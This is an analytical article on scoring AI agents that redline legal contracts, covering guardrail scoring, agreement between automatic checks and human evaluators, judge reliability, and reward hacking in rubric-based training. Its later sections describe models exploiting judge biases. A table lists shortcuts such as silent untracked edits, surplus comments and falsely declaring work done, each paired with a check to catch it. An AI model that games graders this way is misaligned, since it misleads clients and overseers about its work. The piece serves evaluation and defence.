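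| 6. Judge the comments | Finds each comment and its anchor with code, then asks the judges about its content | Points, or the task for a leaked fallback position |

Code can do nearly all of the first four steps. It makes sense to run them first because they take little compute, and because step 2 produces a list of the agent's own revisions. Without that list, a judge on the third turn could credit the agent with a clause that Wexler inserted.

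The first step can remove many files. For their benchmark WordEval, Park and colleagues gave human evaluators 303 Word files that agents had edited. Of these, 41 either wouldn't open in Word or failed checks on their internal structure. In the full benchmark, Codex with GPT-5.6 returned a broken file or no file in 18.4 percent of cases, while Claude Code with Opus 5 never returned a broken file.

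### Which failures should sink the whole task?

One reasonable rule is to fail the task for serious harm that the markup hides, such as an untracked change to the liability cap, or that Hadley can't undo after sending the file, such as a leaked fallback position. Faults that both sides can see and work around, such as a retyped clause, would only lower the score.

Other benchmarks mix the two kinds of penalty. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AutomationBench-AA, which tests agents on workflows across simulated business software. It divides checks into objectives, which the agent has to make true, and guardrails, which are true at the start and must stay true. An agent that breaks any guardrail scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of objectives it completes. The reject-all test works as a guardrail because the untouched draft passes it.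 FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, similarly gives a zero for failing any "blocking" check.

The table applies three scoring rules to an invented task with 20 criteria, ten of which call for accepting the other side's edits.

| What the agent returns | Criteria met | Average score | All-pass | Guardrails, then average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct redline | 20 | 100% | pass | 100% |
| The same, without one useful comment | 19 | 95% | fail | 95% |
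| All the right edits, plus a silent cut to the liability clause | 20 | 100% | pass | 0% |
| The draft, untouched | 10 | 50% | fail | 50% |

The third agent does the most harm, and only the guardrail catches it, because no criterion covers a clause the agent had no reason to change. The guardrail doesn't catch the untouched draft, so the grader still needs separate scores for the "accept" and "reject" criteria.

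A guardrail can be too sensitive. An agent that straightens one quotation mark without tracking the change has technically made a silent edit, but a zero would be too harsh. Artificial Analysis and Harvey faced the same problem when they added a check for hallucinations (claims that the source documents don't support) to their version of Harvey's legal benchmark. According to Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, only a material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, sets the task's score to zero. The site reports minor ones but does not penalise them.

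A redline grader can divide the work in the same way. Code finds every untracked difference, and a judge or a lawyer decides whether each one could affect what either party owes. Most graders could automatically treat a changed number, date, party name, defined term or "not" as material.

The author check needs a similar distinction. A new revision under Wexler's name should fail the task. Attributing a revision to "Customer's counsel" when the task asked for "Ruth Hadley" is a nuisance that she can correct before sending.

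### How well do automatic checks agree with people?

WordEval, from Microsoft and the Korean university KAIST, gives the most direct evidence on whether code can judge a Word edit as people do. Ten of its 231 commands concern annotations. Three insert or format footnotes and endnotes, four add or delete comments, and three turn on tracking, accept all changes or reject all changes. No command makes a tracked edit to the wording or replies to a comment. The checks can read a comment's author, its position among the comments and whether its thread is resolved. For tracked changes, they read the number of revisions and the tracking setting, which are weak evidence about a redline.

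Across the eight agents, the annotation edits for which the paper gives pooled results came up 51 times within longer requests, and 50 passed. When the agents made each edit as a separate request, only 43 passed, and all eight that failed had passed in the longer request. Park and colleagues explain that a check of the final state can pass because of some other edit, or because nothing needed doing, so the gap doesn't mean that long requests are easier. For example, a check that shapes are no longer grouped passes if there was never a group. Similarly, a check that a contract has no tracked changes left would pass whether the agent had resolved them properly or lost them by flattening the file. The 51 cases also leave out runs that returned no file.

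Park and colleagues then compared several automatic methods with human judgment. Three people opened each agent's file in Word beside the original and decided whether the agent had followed the instruction. Removing the broken files and four without a clear majority left 258 files, of which people passed 167 and failed 91.

| Method | Bad files accepted | Good files rejected | Wrong verdicts out of 258 |
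|---|---|---|---|
| Checks through Word's object model | 5 (5.5%) | 28 (16.8%) | 33 |
| Word's Compare function | 2 (2.2%) | 100 (59.9%) | 102 |
| Screenshots, looser threshold | 41 (45.1%) | 27 (16.2%) | 68 |
| Screenshots, stricter threshold | 7 (7.7%) | 46 (27.5%) | 53 |
| AI judge | 11 (12.1%) | 20 (12.0%) | 31 |

The object checks compare properties of the file with those of a reference document, while the human evaluators had instructions to pass any valid way of doing the task. This difference probably explains many of the 28 good files that the checks rejected, although the paper doesn't break them down. The checks can be so strict that one failed Opus 5 for putting an invisible character into an equation, even though the equation looked exactly the same.

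Compare rejected three in five good files. It reported every SmartArt diagram as one shape deleted and another inserted, whether or not the edit was right, so it rejected all 13 correct ones. The paper doesn't explain the other 87 rejections. A method that treats almost any difference as an error will reject a lot of acceptable work, but it will also rarely accept a bad file.

The screenshot method gives two page images a similarity score. A small mistake changes few pixels, so at the looser threshold (0.99) nearly half of the bad files passed. Raising the threshold to 0.999 caught most of those files but also failed correct files over small differences. Even at the stricter setting, the method passed a document whose page number had the wrong header style. Changing "thirty" to "sixty" on a full page of contract text would probably alter the image just as little.

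The AI judge, GPT-6 Astra with tools for inspecting documents, saw the instruction and both files but no reference. It made the fewest mistakes overall, two fewer than the object checks, but accepted more than twice as many bad files as they did. The paper doesn't analyse the judge's errors.

Requiring a file to pass both the object checks and the AI judge would catch more bad files, but it would also reject more good ones. If their errors were independent, the two together would accept under 1 percent of the bad files and reject about 27 percent of the good ones. A redline grader that can fail a task at several steps has the same tradeoff. If five steps each wrongly rejected 3 percent of good work, about 14 percent of flawless redlines would score zero.

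Testing the grader on files of known quality is therefore worthwhile. Park and colleagues ran their checks on the reference document for each of the 303 cases, and every document passed. A redline grader should be tested the same way on lawyers' redlines, because a reference made by the same software as the checks will naturally pass them. Each task should preferably have several of these redlines. The grader should also be tested on good redlines with one added fault, such as a silent edit or a swapped author name.

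The rates in the table won't carry over to contracts, because WordEval's documents are short and its tasks involve fonts, charts and shapes more than wording. Compare might do better on plain paragraphs, and an AI judge might do worse on an indemnity clause than on a bold heading.

### All-pass scoring

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark shows how much the scoring rule can affect the result. The benchmark launched with more than 1,200 tasks and more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task, according to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026). The argument for requiring an agent to meet every criterion in a task is that a client can't rely on a contract review that is only mostly complete. If a review finds 59 problems but misses an uncapped indemnity, a lawyer still has to reread the whole contract to find it.

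As a result, very good averages become low scores. These are the figures Vals AI published on November 19, 2026 for Harvey's 120 private tasks. The last column shows how many tasks each model would pass if the criteria were independent, like 60 separate tosses of a heavily weighted coin.

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks passed | Tasks passed if criteria were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% | 10.4% |
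| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| Wonder Full | 96.1% | 23.3% | 9.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% | 3.6% |

The calculation is just the criteria rate multiplied by itself 60 times:

```
0.963^60 = 0.104
```

The models pass far more tasks than they would if each criterion failed independently, so their failures must cluster in the same tasks. An agent that misunderstands one issue can fail several criteria about it, and some tasks are harder than others. The gap was even wider in July, when Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5 met 93.6 percent of criteria and passed 14.2 percent of tasks, compared with the roughly 2 percent expected if failures were independent. Clustering also explains how Muse Ember can meet slightly fewer criteria than Wonder Full but pass more tasks.

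Most failures are probably fairly narrow. Argon misses an average of about 2.2 criteria per task, or about three per failed task. All-pass scoring doesn't show whether those three include a fatal error in the governing-law clause or are all missing cross-references. Artificial Analysis also reports a near-pass rate, the share of tasks where the agent missed at most one or two criteria.

Scores have risen quickly. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) presented Harvey's own first results in May, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 7.1 percent. The tasks, software and judges have changed since then, so the rise from 7 to 27 percent is only a rough guide to progress. In the same study, agents that checked a draft and then revised it scored 1.5 points higher on average, while those that skipped review scored 1.2 points lower, both large differences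 when the best score was only 7.1 percent.

None of these scores measures redlining alone, because the benchmark covers 24 practice areas and its tasks also produce memos, reports and spreadsheets. A model could pass a quarter of the tasks and still be poor at tracked changes.

### How much depends on the judge?

Vals AI uses two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each judge passes or fails every task, and the final score is the average of their pass rates. Argon's score of 27.08 percent works out to 65 passes in 240 verdicts. Because 65 is odd, the judges must have disagreed on at least one task.

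Two judges who agree on 94 percent of criteria may still not be very reliable. When agents meet about 95 percent of criteria, two judges who each passed 95 percent at random would agree on 90.5 percent. All-pass scoring also magnifies any disagreement. Judges who differ on 5 percent of criteria differ on three in a typical task. Unless those disputes are concentrated in a few tasks, about 95 percent of tasks will have at least one disputed criterion.

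When work must meet every criterion to pass, a judge's mistakes can fail flawless work. If a judge wrongly fails one satisfied criterion in a hundred, and its errors are independent, perfect work with 60 criteria passes only 55 percent of the time. At three in a hundred, it passes 16 percent of the time. Real errors cluster, so the effect is probably smaller, but a score of 27 percent doesn't necessarily mean that 73 percent of the work was defective.

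*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how often judges make such errors. It compares several judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models. On medical questions, GPT-5 disagreed with the majority on 7.4 percent of criteria, passing 4.4 percent that the majority failed and failing 3.0 percent that the majority passed. GPT-4o-mini disagreed on 17.1 percent. The answers came from a small model, so they probably had more borderline cases than a frontier agent's work. Judges may also make different mistakes on contracts.

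How a benchmark combines its judges' verdicts also affects the score. Vals AI used to count a criterion as met only if both judges passed it, and now averages their pass rates. If the judges disagree on 5 percent of criteria, the new method gives a rate 2.5 points higher for the same work, so criteria rates from before and after the change can't be compared.

The two public leaderboards both use Harvey's private tasks, so comparing them shows the effect of changing the rest of the setup. Artificial Analysis runs the agents with its own software, uses three newer judges and gives no credit for work with a material hallucination.

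| Model | Tasks passed, Vals AI | Tasks passed, Artificial Analysis | Criteria met, Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 91.2% | 0.36 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

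Astra is fourth of the five on one board and first on the other. Its low rate of hallucinations must explain part of the difference, but the table doesn't show how much, because the boards also differ in software, judges and model settings. The hallucination check has its clearest effect on Muse Spark 1.3. On the rubric alone, that model would look like the strongest of the published top 15, since it met the most criteria (96.0 percent). But it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and passed only 8.9 percent of tasks.

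Small gaps on either board also mean little. With 120 tasks, a score of 27 percent has a standard error of about four points, which is more than the gap between Argon and Wonder Full. Comparing two models task by task would measure the gap more precisely, because both attempt the same tasks.

### What happens when the score becomes a training target

A benchmark measures an agent that wasn't built to pass it, at least in theory. Harvey trained its Tenet model directly on rubric scores, through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes about 1,750 training tasks with an average of 50 criteria each. An LLM judge, Kimi 2.6, marks each attempt, and the reward has three parts:

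```
reward = weight × share of criteria met
       + weight × number of legal issues solved
       + bonus if every criterion is met
```

The first part gives credit for partial progress, which all-pass scoring alone would not. The second encourages the model to solve whole issues instead of meeting only the easy criteria. The bonus matches how the benchmark scores the work.

The model makes eight attempts at each task, and training compares them with each other, so small judging errors matter. Suppose seven attempts meet 45 criteria and the eighth gets credit for 46. Because the method scales differences by the spread within the group, the eighth attempt scores about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, even if the judge was wrong about the extra criterion. Harvey judges near-tied groups again to reduce this noise. It also gives a small advantage to shorter work within each group.

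Rejudging removes random errors, but not a mistake that the judge makes consistently. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of three things:

```
judge's score = true quality + bias + noise
```

Noise in the score averages out over many attempts, but bias remains, and a model can learn to increase it. The paper's examples of bias are preferences for long answers, flattery and work that includes a statement that it is correct. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score by exploiting such a bias.

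Mahmoud and colleagues observed this when they trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular intervals, they counted how many of the model's newly earned criteria were rejected by all three members of a stronger panel.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
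| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had stopped improving, so the training score didn't show that improvement had stopped. The judge made three kinds of error in roughly equal numbers: it passed a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, gave credit for points the answer only implied, or accepted something on the right topic that didn't make the required point. On a contract, an error of the first kind would be passing "raises the cap and excludes data breaches from it" when the agent had only raised the cap.

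A stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. After a model was trained with one on medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8 percent of prompts, but the same judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. One likely reason is that 90.2 percent of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, while only 8.6 percent depended on their being correct or leaving something out. The researchers present this link as a correlation, and they ran each training setup only once.

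Redline rubrics may have the same bias, because a criterion like "adds a mutual indemnity" is easier to write than a list of every clause that the agent should leave alone. The reject-all test catches untracked changes to those clauses but not needless tracked ones, so the rubric or the size measure has to catch those.

### Five ways to raise a redline score without better work

Nobody has published a study of reward hacking on redlines. The table lists plausible shortcuts and separates what researchers have seen from what is inference.

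| Shortcut | Why it might pay | Check that catches it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all the other side's edits in place | Many later-turn criteria call for acceptance | Separate "accept" and "reject" scores, compared with an unedited file | Models accepted too much in RedlineBench; no proof that rubric training caused it |
| Make only tiny edits | A reward for brevity or small edits | Score size only on edits that pass on substance, and check linked clauses | Inference |
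| Add surplus comments | A rubric may reward any mention of a point | Precision, total length and the check for leaks | Training made medical and scientific answers longer; for comments it is inference |
| Fix the text silently | The final text meets the rubric, and no marked words count against the edit | Undoing the agent's revisions | Agents made unrequested changes in OfficeEditBench; no sign that they did it for reward |
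| Declare that the work is done | A judge may believe the declaration | Comparing the claim with the tracked changes | A known judge bias; for redlines it is inference |

The shortcuts also interact. A penalty for long markup discourages agents from retyping clauses, but it encourages them to make untracked edits, which don't count as markup. If the judge reads flattened text, untracked edits don't lower the rubric score either. A developer who adds the length penalty therefore has to add the undo test with it.

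Surplus comments could raise the score under a reward like Harvey's even if most of them are useless. If one of five defensive comments happens to satisfy the last unmet criterion, the attempt also earns the all-criteria bonus. Harvey's preference for shorter work would count against the extra comments, but Harvey hasn't published the size of that preference or of the bonus, so it's impossible to tell which is stronger. Harvey's description doesn't mention a separate reward for tracking changes or for leaving other clauses alone, although individual rubrics may cover both.

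Developers can put the mechanical checks directly into the reward, so that an attempt with a material silent edit gets a reward of zero. An agent can't sway a text comparison with persuasive writing, as it might sway a judge. Early in training, though, all eight attempts at a task may fail the check and get the same zero, so the model can't learn which one was better. A penalty that grows with the number of untracked words could give those attempts different rewards, and the developer could switch to a strict zero later.

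*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on satisfying any particular one. Leaving out 30 to 50 percent worked best on medical and science questions. A second version drops similar criteria together, so that a near-duplicate doesn't keep rewarding the same trick. This improved the results further. For a redline, this would mean dropping all the criteria about the liability cap at once. The tracking and author checks should stay on throughout, because dropping them would sometimes reward silent edits.

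A developer also needs a test that wasn't used in training, as RedlineBench was for Tenet. Harvey reports that Tenet also beat its base model on the corporate law part of APEX-Agents, which wasn't used in training either. But both benchmarks use LLM judges with rubrics, so they could share a weakness with the training reward, such as rewarding surplus comments. A more demanding test, suggested by Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, is to show lawyers redlines from before and after training, without the rubric or the models' names, and ask which they would rather send to the other side.
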